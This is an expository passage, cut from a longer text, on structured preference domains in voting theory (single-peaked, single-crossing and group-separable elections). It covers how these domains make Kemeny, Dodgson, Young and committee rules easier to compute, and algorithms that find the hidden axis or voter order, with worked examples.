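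This theorem does not cover single-crossing elections, but the four-voter pattern they forbid gives a simple upper bound for large electorates. Given two pairs of candidates with no candidate in common, a random voter has each of the four possible combinations of preferences with probability 1/4. In a single-crossing election, at least one combination must be absent. The probability of this among n random voters is at most 4 × (3/4)ⁿ, which is about two in a million for 50 voters, however many other candidates there are.

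Random elections often have a Condorcet winner even when none of these structures is present. Lackner and Lackner consider another model, in which every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. With 25 voters and three candidates, only 7% of elections in this model are single-peaked. Elections in which some candidate is never first are equally rare, as are those in which some candidate is never in the middle, so value restriction holds in at most 21%. Yet 94% have a Condorcet winner. In most of these elections, the winner exists because of how many voters hold each ranking.

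Lackner and Lackner conclude that even a small set of real votes is very unlikely to be single-peaked by chance. Their calculation assumes voters form their rankings independently. In the *Pólya urn model*, by contrast, voters tend to copy one another. An urn contains one ball for each possible ranking, and each voter draws a ball, then returns it with extra copies of the same ball. If the number of extra copies equals the original number of balls, the second voter has about a 50% chance of drawing the same ranking as the first. With five candidates, at least 43% of ten-voter elections and at least 12% of 50-voter elections are then single-peaked.

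## Do these conditions also make other voting rules behave well or easier to compute?

Three well-known rules extend the Condorcet rule to elections without a Condorcet winner, but all three are NP-hard:

- Kemeny's rule, which minimises the total swap distance to the votes, is NP-hard even with four voters.
- Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a rule in 1876. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates in the votes that would make her the Condorcet winner. The lowest score wins.
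- Under H. Peyton Young's rule of 1977, a candidate's score is the smallest number of voters who would have to leave for her to become a weak Condorcet winner. Again the lowest score wins.

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved the first results showing that the winner under some voting rules is hard to compute. They remarked that a winner's mandate might expire before anyone recognised it.

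### When the majority relation settles the result

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the voters' rankings. For each pair of candidates, every voter who disagrees with the chosen order adds one to the total, so the total is smallest if the ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. This is impossible when there is a Condorcet cycle, and the hard part of Kemeny's rule is then choosing which majorities to overrule. If the majority relation is transitive, the majority ranking is the Kemeny ranking.

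The earlier single-peaked votes a b c d, b c d a and c b a d have the majority ranking b c a d. On each of four pairs, exactly one voter disagrees with this ranking, and on the other two pairs nobody does. Its total distance from the votes is therefore 4, the smallest possible for any ranking.

With an even number of voters, strict majority victories are still transitive under all three conditions. Every ranking that is consistent with these victories is a Kemeny ranking, however it orders tied candidates.

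Young's rule also becomes easy to compute. A weak Condorcet winner has a score of zero, so the Young winners are exactly the weak Condorcet winners. Under Dodgson's rule, a Condorcet winner needs no swaps and so wins. With an even number of voters, there may be only weak Condorcet winners, who each need some swaps. Felix Brandt and colleagues found a fast method for this case when votes are single-peaked. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2018), in *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, found one for single-crossing votes. They proved that only weak Condorcet winners can win, and that each one's score is the number of rivals she ties with.

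A guaranteed Condorcet winner is not enough to make Kemeny's ranking easy to compute. Adding a candidate whom every voter ranks first makes any election single-peaked on a star. The new candidate is the Condorcet winner, but ranking the others is as hard as before.

### Computing a score can be harder than finding the winner

Anyone who wants to rank all the candidates by Dodgson's or Young's method needs every candidate's score. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed how to compute Dodgson scores for single-peaked votes. In their example, 101 voters have single-peaked preferences on the axis a, b, c, d, p:

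| Candidates ranked above p | Voters |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 10 |
| b, c, d | 50 |
| c, d | 10 |
| d | 20 |
| none | 11 |

For p to be the Condorcet winner, at most 50 voters can prefer any given rival to p. Currently 10 prefer a, 60 prefer b, 70 prefer c and 90 prefer d, so p must gain 10 votes against b, 20 against c and 40 against d. Each swap moves p past one rival in one vote, so this takes at least 70 swaps.

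Exactly 70 swaps are enough. We move p to the top of 10 of the 50 votes that rank b, c and d above her, and to the top of every vote that ranks only c and d, or only d, above her. When votes are single-peaked, we can always avoid wasted swaps, so p's Dodgson score is the sum of the votes she lacks against each rival.

When votes are single-crossing, a candidate's Dodgson score can exceed the total number of extra votes it needs against its rivals. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a b p c and two rank them a c p b. To beat every rival, p needs one more vote against b, one against c and three against a, five in total. But p must pass b or c before it can pass a in any vote, so it needs two swaps in each of three votes, and its score is six.

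For Young scores, we can delete the voters whose votes we would have changed in the single-peaked case. With single-crossing votes, deleting voters only shifts the median, so we can try each possible median in turn. Elkind and colleagues list the remaining Dodgson cases as open in their 2022 survey. In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time:

| Problem | Single-peaked | Single-crossing | Group-separable |
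|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny ranking | easy | easy | easy |
| Young winner | easy | easy | easy |
| Dodgson winner | easy | easy | easy for odd n |
| Young score | easy | easy | NP-hard |
| Dodgson score | easy | open | open |

### Choosing a committee along the axis

John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed a rule in 1983 for electing a committee of a fixed size. Each voter's representative is the committee member she ranks highest, and her dissatisfaction is the number of candidates she ranks above that member. The rule elects the committee with the lowest total dissatisfaction.

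The majority relation does not determine which committee to choose, and the problem is NP-hard in general. Trying every committee quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 members from 100 candidates.

For single-peaked votes, Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann gave a fast method in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (2014). It uses dynamic programming, which means storing the best answers to smaller problems and building on them. Suppose eight voters choose three of five candidates, and their votes are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, e. The last five columns give each voter's dissatisfaction if that candidate represents her:

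| Voters | Vote | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a b c d e | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | b a c d e | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | b c a d e | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | c d b e a | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | d c e b a | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | e d c b a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We build committees from left to right. For each size and each candidate, we store only the best committee that has this candidate as its rightmost member:

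| Size | Rightmost a | Rightmost b | Rightmost c | Rightmost d | Rightmost e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 10 | 11 | 17 | 25 |
| 2 | – | 8 (a, b) | 5 (b, c) | 4 (b, d) | 6 (b, e) |
| 3 | – | – | 3 (a, b, c) | 2 (a, b, d) | 3 (b, c, e) |

To find the best committee of three that ends in d, we add d to each stored pair that ends further left. If we add d to a and b, the last three voters in the list prefer d to b, so their dissatisfaction falls by 1, 3 and 2, and the total drops from 8 to 2. Adding d to b and c lowers the total only from 5 to 3. The committee a, b, d is therefore the best one ending in d, and it is also the best of all committees of three. It comes from the pair a, b, the worst of the four stored pairs, so we need to store one committee for each rightmost member.

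The method works because the improvement from adding d depends only on d and the previous rightmost member. Suppose the committee is a and b, and the candidates lie in the order a, b, d from left to right. A voter represented by a prefers a to b. She cannot also prefer d to b, because her preferences would then have a valley at b, so she does not switch to d. Only voters represented by b can switch.

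This takes about m²n steps, or 10 million for 100 candidates and 1,000 voters. Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*, reduced the time to nearly that needed to read the votes. They also handle votes that become single-peaked when a known set of candidates is deleted, though each candidate in that set roughly doubles the time.

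A variant of the rule minimises the dissatisfaction of the worst-represented voter, and it can be computed by an even simpler method. Suppose the committee in the example must include at least one of each voter's top two candidates. Each voter's top two are neighbours on the axis, so we can move from left to right and add a candidate only when it is the right-hand candidate in the top two of a voter who has no representative yet. This adds b and then d, so a committee of two is enough.

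### Districts on the line of voters

For single-crossing votes, we build the committee along the line of voters instead. Piotr Skowron and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates* (2013) that the voters each committee member represents form an unbroken stretch of the line. If a represented two voters and b represented someone between them, the preference between a and b would switch twice along the line, which the single-crossing condition forbids.

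The best committee of k members for the first i voters therefore consists of one representative for the last district, plus the best committee of k − 1 members for the voters before that district. We only need to try every starting point and every representative for the last district. *Proportional Representation under Single-Crossing Preferences Revisited* (Constantinescu and Elkind, 2020) gives a faster version that also works when the voters form a tree. However, the problem remains NP-hard for votes that are single-peaked on a tree of candidates, unless the tree has a special shape, such as a star.

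These conditions help less with Burt Monroe's 1995 rule, under which all committee members must represent equally many voters, up to rounding. Finding a winning committee is NP-hard for single-crossing votes when dissatisfaction is counted as above. Elkind and colleagues list the complexity for single-peaked votes as open.

### Why group-separable votes are an exception

Faliszewski, Karpov and Obraztsova proved that the Chamberlin–Courant rule stays NP-hard for group-separable votes. The difficulty comes from caterpillar trees, in which candidates split off one at a time. On such a tree, a voter's top two candidates can be any pair.

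Elkind and colleagues use this freedom in a short proof for a version of the rule in which a voter is satisfied if one of her top two candidates is elected. They start with any network of points joined by lines, and treat each point as a candidate and each line as a voter whose top two candidates are its end points. A committee that satisfies everyone is then a set of points that touches every line. Finding a smallest such set is an NP-hard problem called vertex cover.

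The same construction fails when preferences are single-peaked on an axis, because a voter's top two candidates must be neighbours and the network is a row of points. In a fully balanced tree, a voter's top two are always one of a few fixed pairs, so the network consists of separate lines. The problem is easy to solve in both cases.

Faliszewski, Karpov and Obraztsova also found an algorithm whose running time depends on the height h of the tree, the number of splits on its longest path. If the committee has members in both branches of a split, each voter's representative comes from the branch she prefers. Which voters a group of members represents therefore depends on whether, at each split above the group, the committee has members in both branches or only one. This gives at most 2^h combinations. With 64 candidates, this limit is 64 for a balanced tree and about 9 billion billion for a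 caterpillar.

Even on balanced trees, which are shallow, the algorithm for Young scores does not run in polynomial time, though it is much faster there than on caterpillars. According to *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, an earlier experiment found that standard optimisation software takes notably longer to compute Dodgson scores on caterpillar elections than on balanced, single-peaked or single-crossing ones.

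Every group-separable election is value-restricted, so the Chamberlin–Courant rule is also NP-hard for value-restricted elections.

### Rules that can miss the Condorcet winner

*Single transferable vote* (STV), also called instant-runoff voting when it elects one person, can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even when votes are single-peaked. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot. Suppose five voters rank the candidates a b c, four rank them b c a and six rank them c b a. These votes are single-peaked, and b is the Condorcet winner. STV eliminates b first, and c then beats a by ten to five.

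If two of the a b c voters had not voted, a would have had only three first places. STV would have eliminated a, and b would have beaten c by seven to six. The two voters prefer b to c, so they would have gained by not voting, which is called a *no-show paradox*.

Under a rule that always elects a weak Condorcet winner, voters cannot get a candidate they prefer elected by staying home if the votes are single-peaked or single-crossing. Suppose a wins, and every voter who then stays home prefers b to a. Their absence increases a's margin over b, so b cannot be the new winner. The same argument applies to any hereditary condition that guarantees a weak Condorcet winner, including group-separability.

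Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, measured how often the paradox can arise under STV. He simulated elections with 3 to 10 candidates and 10, 50 or 100 voters, and used integer programming, a method for solving optimisation problems exactly, to check whether any group of voters could gain by staying at home. With 100 voters, the shares of elections in which some group could gain were:

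| How the votes were drawn | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked, each candidate equally likely to be the favourite | 31% | 68% | 97% |
| Voters spread evenly on a line, ranking candidates by distance | 32% | 71% | 98% |
| Single-peaked, each allowed vote equally likely | 0% | 11% | 45% |
| Single-crossing | 0% | 6% | 20% |

Mohsin describes ten batches of 1,000 elections for each setting. The reported spread between batches is closer to what batches of about 100 would produce, but the gaps in the table are far too large to be due to chance.

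The two single-peaked rows differ because of voters at the extremes. If every allowed vote is equally likely, few voters have a candidate at the end of the axis as their favourite. If every candidate is equally likely to be the favourite, many do, and these are the voters who most often gain by abstaining. The high rates therefore depend on an assumption about where voters stand. They also count elections in which a group could gain by abstaining if it knew all the votes, whether or not any group would actually abstain.

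Some voters could benefit from abstaining with less information. Mohsin simulated elections with five evenly spaced candidates and looked at voters who rank the second candidate from the left first and the leftmost second. When three of these voters abstained, the result was better for them in 14.1% of elections, worse in 1.2%, and unchanged in most.

Clyde Coombs's variant of STV eliminates the candidate with the most last places instead of the fewest first places. It always elects the Condorcet winner when votes are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. In each round, only the remaining candidates at the two ends of the axis can be ranked last. If the Condorcet winner is at one end, she is the favourite of a majority, who all rank the other end last, so she is never eliminated.

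### Structure can also help manipulators

Some researchers see NP-hardness as protection against strategic voting, because a group that wants to change the result may be unable to work out how. Structured votes can remove this protection. Under the veto rule, where the candidate with the fewest last places wins, it is NP-hard in general for a group to work out how to elect its preferred candidate when voters have different weights. The problem becomes easy if all votes must be single-peaked on a known axis, because only the two end candidates can then be ranked last. But under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below her in each vote, the same problem remains NP-hard for single-peaked votes.

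## How can an algorithm find the hidden order of candidates?

The fast method for electing a committee from single-peaked votes moves along the axis, so it needs the axis as input. Often, though, an analyst has only the votes and must find an axis that fits them all or determine that none exists. Checking for the forbidden patterns shows whether such an axis exists but does not produce one.

Knowing the axis also saves voters some effort. *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity* (Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, 2008) describes how an odd number of voters can use it to find the whole majority ranking. Each voter names her favourite, and the median favourite along the axis wins. The majority ranking is itself single-peaked, so second place goes to one of the winner's neighbours on the axis, and a majority vote decides which. Each later place goes to a candidate next to those already ranked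 and is decided in the same way. With 20 candidates this takes at most 18 majority votes, while comparing every pair would take 190.

Testing one axis is quick, because we only have to check whether any voter ranks a candidate below both of its neighbours. Testing every axis takes too long when there are many candidates. With 20 candidates there are about 1.2 billion billion axes, even if we count an axis and its reverse as one. We can narrow the search by starting from one of the votes, since a single vote over m candidates fits only 2^(m−1) axes. That leaves 262,144 axes to test for 20 candidates, again ignoring direction, but for 100 candidates the number of axes left has 30 digits.

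### Zeros and ones

John Bartholdi and Michael Trick published the first fast method in 1986, in a paper on stable matching. Their method uses the interval definition, which requires each voter's top t candidates to form an interval of the axis for every t. It writes each of these top sets as a row of zeros and ones, with one column per candidate and a 1 for each member of the set. A valid axis is then an order of the columns in which the ones in every row are consecutive.

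Elkind and colleagues use an election with three voters, whose votes are e d b c a, e d c b a and d e c a b. The table leaves out repeated rows, rows with a single 1 and rows with no zeros, because these add no requirement:

| Top candidates | Voters | Columns in the order a b c d e | Columns in the order a c e d b |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, e | 1, 2, 3 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| b, d, e | 1 | 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
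| c, d, e | 2, 3 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| b, c, d, e | 1, 2 | 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| a, c, d, e | 3 | 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 |

With the candidates in alphabetical order, two rows have a gap, and each gap is a valley. The second row has a gap at c, which voter 1 ranks below both b and d, and the last row has a gap at b, which voter 3 ranks below both a and c. The order a c e d b has no gaps, so it is an axis for all three votes.

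Finding such an order is known as the consecutive ones problem. Fulkerson and Gross solved it in 1965, and in 1976 Booth and Lueker found an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the table. But the table is much larger than the votes themselves. With 100 candidates and 1,000 voters, the votes have 100,000 entries, while the table has 100,000 rows and 10 million entries. Booth and Lueker's algorithm is also laborious to program.

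### Building the axis from the outside in

A more direct method works on the votes themselves. Doignon and Falmagne (1994) developed it while studying when voters and candidates can be placed on one line so that each voter ranks closer candidates higher. Escoffier and colleagues then reduced the running time to a multiple of mn, the time it takes just to read the votes. The steps below follow a simpler version by Elkind and colleagues.

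Only the two candidates at the ends of an axis can come last in any vote. In each round, we therefore collect the candidates whom at least one voter ranks last among those not yet placed.

- If there are three or more, no axis fits, and we stop.
- If there are two, they take the outermost free places, one on the left and one on the right.
- If there is only one, it takes the outermost free place on one side.

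The choice of side can matter only once there is a candidate at each end. Let l and r be the innermost candidates placed so far on the left and on the right, and let x be a candidate we must place now. Suppose some voter ranks l above x and x above r, and prefers another unplaced candidate y to x. If x went next to l, it would lie between l and y, both of which this voter ranks above x. So x must go next to r. Similarly, if a voter ranks r above x and x above l, and prefers some unplaced candidate to x, then x must go next to l.

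These are the only constraints. If a voter ranks x above both l and r, that ranking is consistent with x on either side. No voter ranks x below both, because in the previous round every voter ranked l or r last.

For the three votes e d b c a, e d c b a and d e c a b, the method takes three rounds:

1. Voters 1 and 2 rank a last, and voter 3 ranks b last. We put a at the left end and b at the right end.
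2. Of the remaining candidates c, d and e, every voter ranks c last. Voter 1 ranks b above c and c above a, and she prefers e to c. If c went next to b, it would lie between e and b, both of which she ranks higher, so c must go next to a. Voters 2 and 3 rank c above both a and b, so they impose no constraint.
3. Voters 1 and 2 rank d last of the remaining two, and voter 3 ranks e last. All three voters rank both d and e above c and b, so either of them can go on either side.

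The result is two axes, a c e d b and a c d e b.

If the method finishes, the axis fits every vote. Suppose some voter had a valley on the axis. She would then rank some candidate x below both of its neighbours, u and w. Because the method fills the axis from the outside in, at least one of these neighbours, say u, was placed before x.

- If w was in place too, u and w were the innermost candidates on the two sides, and every voter ranks x above at least one of those.
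- If w was not yet in place and the other end of the axis was still empty, every voter ranks u below x.
- If w was not yet in place but the other end was occupied, the voter ranks u above x, and therefore x above the innermost candidate on the other side. She also prefers w to x, so the rule would have sent x to that other side.

Each case contradicts the assumption, so there is no valley.

There are at most m rounds, and each round takes only a few comparisons per voter if the computer stores every candidate's position in every vote. Escoffier and colleagues remark that the gain over the table of zeros and ones hardly matters in political elections, which have few candidates. It matters more when the options are combinations of decisions. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations, and the table then has 1,024 times as many entries as the votes.

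### What a failure proves

The method stops without an axis in three situations. Three candidates may come last in the same round, one candidate may have to go on both sides, or two candidates may have to go on the same side. Elkind and colleagues prove that each of these stops reveals one of the two forbidden patterns for single-peaked elections:

| Votes | Where the method stops | Pattern it has found |
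|---|---|---|
| a b c; b c a; c a b | Round 1: a, b and c all come last | Each of a, b and c is last in one vote |
| L d b R; R d b L | Round 2: b must be next to R and also next to L | The two-voter pattern, on all four candidates |
| e d c b a; e a b c d | Round 2: voter 1 requires both b and c to be next to a | The two-voter pattern, on b, c, d and e |
| c d b a; b d c a; b c a d | Round 2: voter 1 requires b, and voter 2 requires c, to be next to a | Each of b, c and d is last of those three in one vote |

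The second row is the earlier election in which everyone considers the centrist d more honest than the centrist b. The first round places L and R at the two ends. Both voters rank b below d. The left-wing voter ranks L above b and b above R, so b must go next to R, but the right-wing voter's ranking requires b to go next to L.

One unusual ballot among thousands can be enough to create such a pattern, so the test is very strict.

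### All the axes that fit

In the worked example, four axes fit the votes: a c e d b, a c d e b and their reverses. Doignon and Falmagne found a short description of all valid axes for any single-peaked election. It uses every set of two or more candidates whom all voters rank above everyone else. The example has two such sets, {d, e} and the full set of five candidates.

If we reverse the stretch of the axis that such a set occupies, we get another valid axis. Any voter's top t candidates either all belong to the set or include all of it, so they still form an interval after the reversal. These reversals produce every valid axis, because the outside-in method can choose either side only when the unplaced candidates form such a set. We can reverse each set or leave it as it is, so k sets give 2ᵏ axes. The full set of candidates always counts, so there are always at least two valid axes.

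Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with nine candidates and three voters, an example that comes from Doignon and Falmagne:

| Voter | Top two | Next two | Next three | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c d | b e | f g a | h i |
| 2 | d c | b e | a f g | i h |
| 3 | c d | e b | a f g | h i |

One axis is h g f b c d e a i. All three voters have the same set of candidates in their top two, top four, top seven and top nine, so 2⁴ = 16 axes fit. The notation h [g f [b [c d] e] a] i represents all of them. We may reverse the order inside any pair of brackets, and we may also reverse the whole row. The notation stays short even when there are far too many axes to list.

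### Reading an axis as a finding

Suppose the nine candidates are politicians and an analyst interprets the axis h g f b c d e a i as a left-right spectrum. Politicians h and g then both appear to be on the left. But reversing the seven middle candidates gives the axis h a e d c b f g i, which fits the votes equally well and puts h next to a, with g near the other end. The votes therefore don't show whether h belongs with g or with a. They do show that a is on the opposite side of the central group from f and g, because this is true on all 16 valid axes. A statement about the order is a finding only if it holds on every valid axis.

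The axis is unique, apart from its direction, exactly when no set of two or more candidates, other than the full set, fills the top places in every vote. So the more the voters agree, the less an algorithm can learn about the axis from their votes. If they all have the same top two, for example, several axes fit, however many voters there are. Escoffier and colleagues calculated that 2ʲ different votes over m candidates, with j between 1 and m − 1, can leave up to 2^(m−j) axes. With ten candidates, four different votes can leave up to 256 axes. More than 256 different votes always leave only one axis and its reverse, but two opposite votes are enough for that.

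Escoffier and colleagues regard a large number of axes as a drawback for anyone who wants to learn about the candidates. Having many axes helps, though, when more people are still to vote, because a new vote is then more likely to fit one of them. Escoffier and colleagues also point out that the hidden axis may be an unknown combination of several criteria. An axis of restaurants, for example, might mix price with formality. The algorithm gives only an order, which the analyst has to interpret.

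An axis that fits only two or three votes over a few candidates is weak evidence that voters judge the candidates along one dimension, because small sets of random votes often fit an axis too. The evidence is much stronger when the axis fits hundreds of different voters.

### Trees, circles and parties

Fast detection is also possible for some relatives of the single-peaked condition. For single-caved votes, we can reverse every vote and look for an ordinary axis. Elkind and colleagues report algorithms that take time proportional to mn to check whether votes are single-peaked on a tree or on a circle. Trick published an early algorithm for trees in 1989. Escoffier and colleagues note that it resembles the outside-in method but may return a branching tree even when a line would fit. For some multidimensional versions, it is still unknown whether a fast method exists.

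*Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections* (2025) applies the outside-in idea to parties that each have several possible candidates. Its algorithm places the extreme parties first, then checks whether any vote restricts where the next ones can go. Finally, it checks the finished order against all the votes.

### When votes are incomplete

Some voters are unable or unwilling to rank every candidate, and sometimes the organisers have collected only part of their preferences. In *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019), Fitzsimmons and Lackner ask whether we can fill in the missing comparisons so that the completed votes all fit one axis. Finding such an axis can be *NP-complete*, which means that the problem is NP-hard even though we can quickly check whether a proposed axis works.

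| What each voter provides | No complete vote | At least one complete vote |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking with ties, or a ballot that stops after the top few | about m²n steps | about mn steps |
| A ranking of some candidates, and nothing about the others | NP-complete | about m³n steps |
| Any consistent set of pairwise comparisons | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The table of zeros and ones also works for rankings with ties, so finding the order remains easy. For each voter and each candidate c, we write a row with a 1 for every candidate the voter ranks at least as high as c. A ballot that stops early counts as a ranking in which all unlisted candidates tie for last place.

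If one voter ranks all the candidates, her vote can guide the search. We place the candidates from her last choice to her first, each in the leftmost or rightmost open position, and use the other votes to decide the side.

Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove the first hardness result using Betweenness, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of objects has an order that satisfies a list of requirements such as "b lies between a and c". For each requirement, they create two voters who rank only these three candidates. One ranks a and b above c, so c cannot be in the middle, and the other ranks b and c above a, so a cannot be in the middle. Any axis for these voters must therefore satisfy every requirement, so a fast method for finding such an axis would also solve Betweenness quickly.

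Even with one complete vote, deciding whether a suitable axis exists remains NP-complete if the other voters provide only scattered comparisons. Suppose that a, b, c and x stand on the axis in this order, and that a voter prefers a to b and x to c. She has not compared b with c, but whichever of them she likes less lies in a valley, so her vote cannot be completed to fit the axis. Fitzsimmons and Lackner use such hidden valleys to encode another NP-complete problem, which asks whether a set of objects can be divided into two parts so that no group on a given list of three-member groups falls entirely into one part. The complete vote ranks x first, and the two parts are the candidates to the left and to the right of x. For each group, one voter's comparisons produce a hidden valley if all three members are on the same side.

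The easy cases in the table include the most common kinds of ranked ballot. The hard cases are more likely to come up in surveys that ask each person to compare a few pairs.

Incomplete votes that fit an axis can still produce a majority cycle. Suppose two voters submit a b c, one submits b c a, and two list only c. If we complete the last two votes as c b a, all five fit the axis a, b, c, and b is the Condorcet winner. But if we count only the preferences that voters expressed, a beats b by two to one, b beats c by three to two, and c beats a by three to two.

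## How can an algorithm find a hidden order of voters or a hidden grouping of candidates?

To test whether votes are single-crossing, an algorithm has to order the voters instead of the candidates. Twenty voters can be ordered in about 1.2 billion billion ways, counting an order and its reverse as one, but if their votes all differ, the swap distances between them leave only one order to check. To test whether votes are group-separable, an algorithm divides the candidates into smaller and smaller groups, using a single voter's ranking to find where each division could fall.

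### Sorting the voters by distance

In a single-crossing order, a voter's distance to another is the sum of the distances along the way, so it grows as we move away from her in either direction. The vote farthest from hers must therefore be at one end of the line. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, base a three-step method on this fact:

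1. Choose any voter and find the vote farthest from hers.
2. Sort all the voters by their distance from that vote.
3. Check whether each pair of candidates changes places at most once along the resulting order.

Here is an example with five voters and four candidates. The last five columns give the swap distances between the votes:

| Voter | Vote | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
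| 1 | b d a c | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | d c b a | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | b a d c | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | a b c d | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | d b c a | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

If we start from voter 1, the farthest voters are 2 and 4, both at distance 3. They are the two ends of the line, so we can sort from either. Sorting by distance from voter 2 gives the order 2, 5, 1, 3, 4, with distances 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6. Along this order, the pair (b, c) swaps first, then (b, d) and (a, c) together, then (a, d), and finally (a, b) and (c, d) together. Each of the six pairs swaps exactly once, so the election is single-crossing.

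The third step is necessary because sorting produces an order for any election, whether or not it is single-crossing. In the three-voter Condorcet cycle, the distance between any two votes is 2, so whichever vote we take as the end, the other two tie even though they differ. This cannot happen in a single-crossing election, where two votes at the same distance from an end are identical.

With 100 candidates, checking every pair means 4,950 comparisons per voter. Elkind and colleagues describe a faster check that uses only distances. At each step along the order, the distance from the first voter must grow by the full distance between the two neighbouring voters. In the example, 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 + 2 = 6. If a pair of candidates changed places and later changed back, the distance from the first voter would grow by less than the full amount at the step where they changed back. For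 m candidates, a computer can find each distance in about m log m operations by sorting one vote into the order of the other and counting the swaps needed.

### How the running time came down

Doignon and Falmagne, who developed the outside-in method for finding an axis, also published a fast method for single-crossing votes in 1994. They wrote in the language of psychometrics, and according to Elkind and colleagues, economists and computer scientists overlooked their work until recently. The last column of this table gives the rough number of steps for 100 candidates and 1,000 voters, ignoring constant factors:

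| Method | Year | Running time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the voters into the line one after another | 1994 | n² + nm log m | 1.7 million |
| Try every voter as the first in line | 2012 | n²m log m | 660 million |
| Look for consecutive ones, or split the voters pair by pair | 2013 | nm² | 10 million |
| Compare every voter with two reference voters | 2022 | nm log m | 660,000 |
| Find the farthest vote, then sort | 2025 | nm √(log m) | 260,000 |

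In 2013, Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger gave two methods for finding a hidden order of voters. One uses the consecutive ones problem again, with a column for each voter, a row for each ordered pair of candidates, and a 1 where the voter prefers the first candidate to the second. The other starts with all voters in one group and goes through the pairs of candidates, each time separating the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other.

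The 2022 algorithm by Elkind and colleagues picks two voters with different votes and computes only the distances from these two. In the example, we can pick voters 1 and 2, who are 3 swaps apart, and place voter 2 to the right of voter 1, which gives them the scores 0 and +3. Voter 5 is 2 swaps from voter 1 and 1 from voter 2. Since 2 + 1 = 3, she is between them and gets the score +2, her distance from voter 1. Voter 3 is 1 swap from voter 1 and 4 from voter 2. Since 1 + 3 = 4, she is to the left of voter 1 and gets the score −1. Voter 4 gets −3 in the same way. Sorting the voters by score gives the order 4, 3, 1, 5, 2, the reverse of the order we found before. If, for some voter, none of the three distances between her and the two chosen voters is the sum of the other two, the election is not single-crossing.

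With 1,000 voters there are 499,500 distances between pairs of votes. This algorithm needs about 4,000 of them, including those for the final check, and the method of Baharav and colleagues needs about 3,000. Elkind and colleagues left open whether the running time can fall to mn, the time it takes to read the votes. The 2025 method comes close but does not reach it.

Baharav and colleagues also show how to find a forbidden pattern when an election fails the test. The patterns that single-crossing elections forbid involve at most six candidates, so if we divide the candidates into seven groups, we can delete at least one group and still have a violation. The algorithm tests the seven smaller elections, keeps one that still fails, and repeats this until only a few candidates are left. It then does the same with the voters. The election shrinks each round, so the total time is only a constant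 factor more than that of a single test.

A similar idea detects votes that are single-crossing on a tree. After merging identical votes, we join two voters with a line unless some third voter's distances from the two add up to the distance between them. Elkind and colleagues prove that the election is single-crossing on a tree exactly when the resulting network is a tree, and that no other tree fits. In the earlier example with the votes a b c d, a c b d, a b d c and b a c d, the first vote is one swap from each of the others, which are two swaps from one another, so the network is a star. Without the first voter, the other three form a triangle, so no tree fits.

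### Dividing the candidates

Group separability is a condition on every set of two or more candidates, and with 20 candidates there are more than a million such sets. The algorithm that Elkind and colleagues describe has to split only 19 of them.

To test whether an election is group-separable, an algorithm starts with the full set of candidates and the first voter's ranking. Any valid split must put the top k candidates of this ranking in one group and the rest in the other, so with m candidates there are only m − 1 splits to check. A split works if every other voter ranks those k candidates in either the top k places or the bottom k places. If no split works, the election is not group-separable. Otherwise the algorithm divides the set at a split that works and repeats the search within each part.

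In the earlier election with six cities, the first voter's ranking is Austin, Calgary, Bergen, Nice, Madrid, Lisbon:

1. A cut after Austin fails because the second voter ranks Austin fifth. A cut after Calgary works, since Austin and Calgary fill the top two or the bottom two places in every vote. The later cuts all fail.
2. Austin and Calgary split into single cities.
3. Among the four European cities, only the cut after Bergen works.
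4. Nice, Madrid and Lisbon appear in this order in three votes and in the reverse order in the fourth. We can cut after Nice or after Madrid.

If several cuts work, the algorithm can use any of them. Group separability is hereditary, so if the whole election has the property, both parts have it too, and the choice of cut cannot block a later one.

The algorithm can skip most of the sets, such as Calgary, Nice and Lisbon, because its splits form a tree that fits all the votes, so any other set splits at the lowest node that has the whole set below it. For Calgary, Nice and Lisbon, this is the split between the continents, which separates Calgary from the other two.

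One extra vote can make the algorithm fail. If a fifth voter ranked Bergen between Austin and Calgary, the full set would lose its only valid cut.

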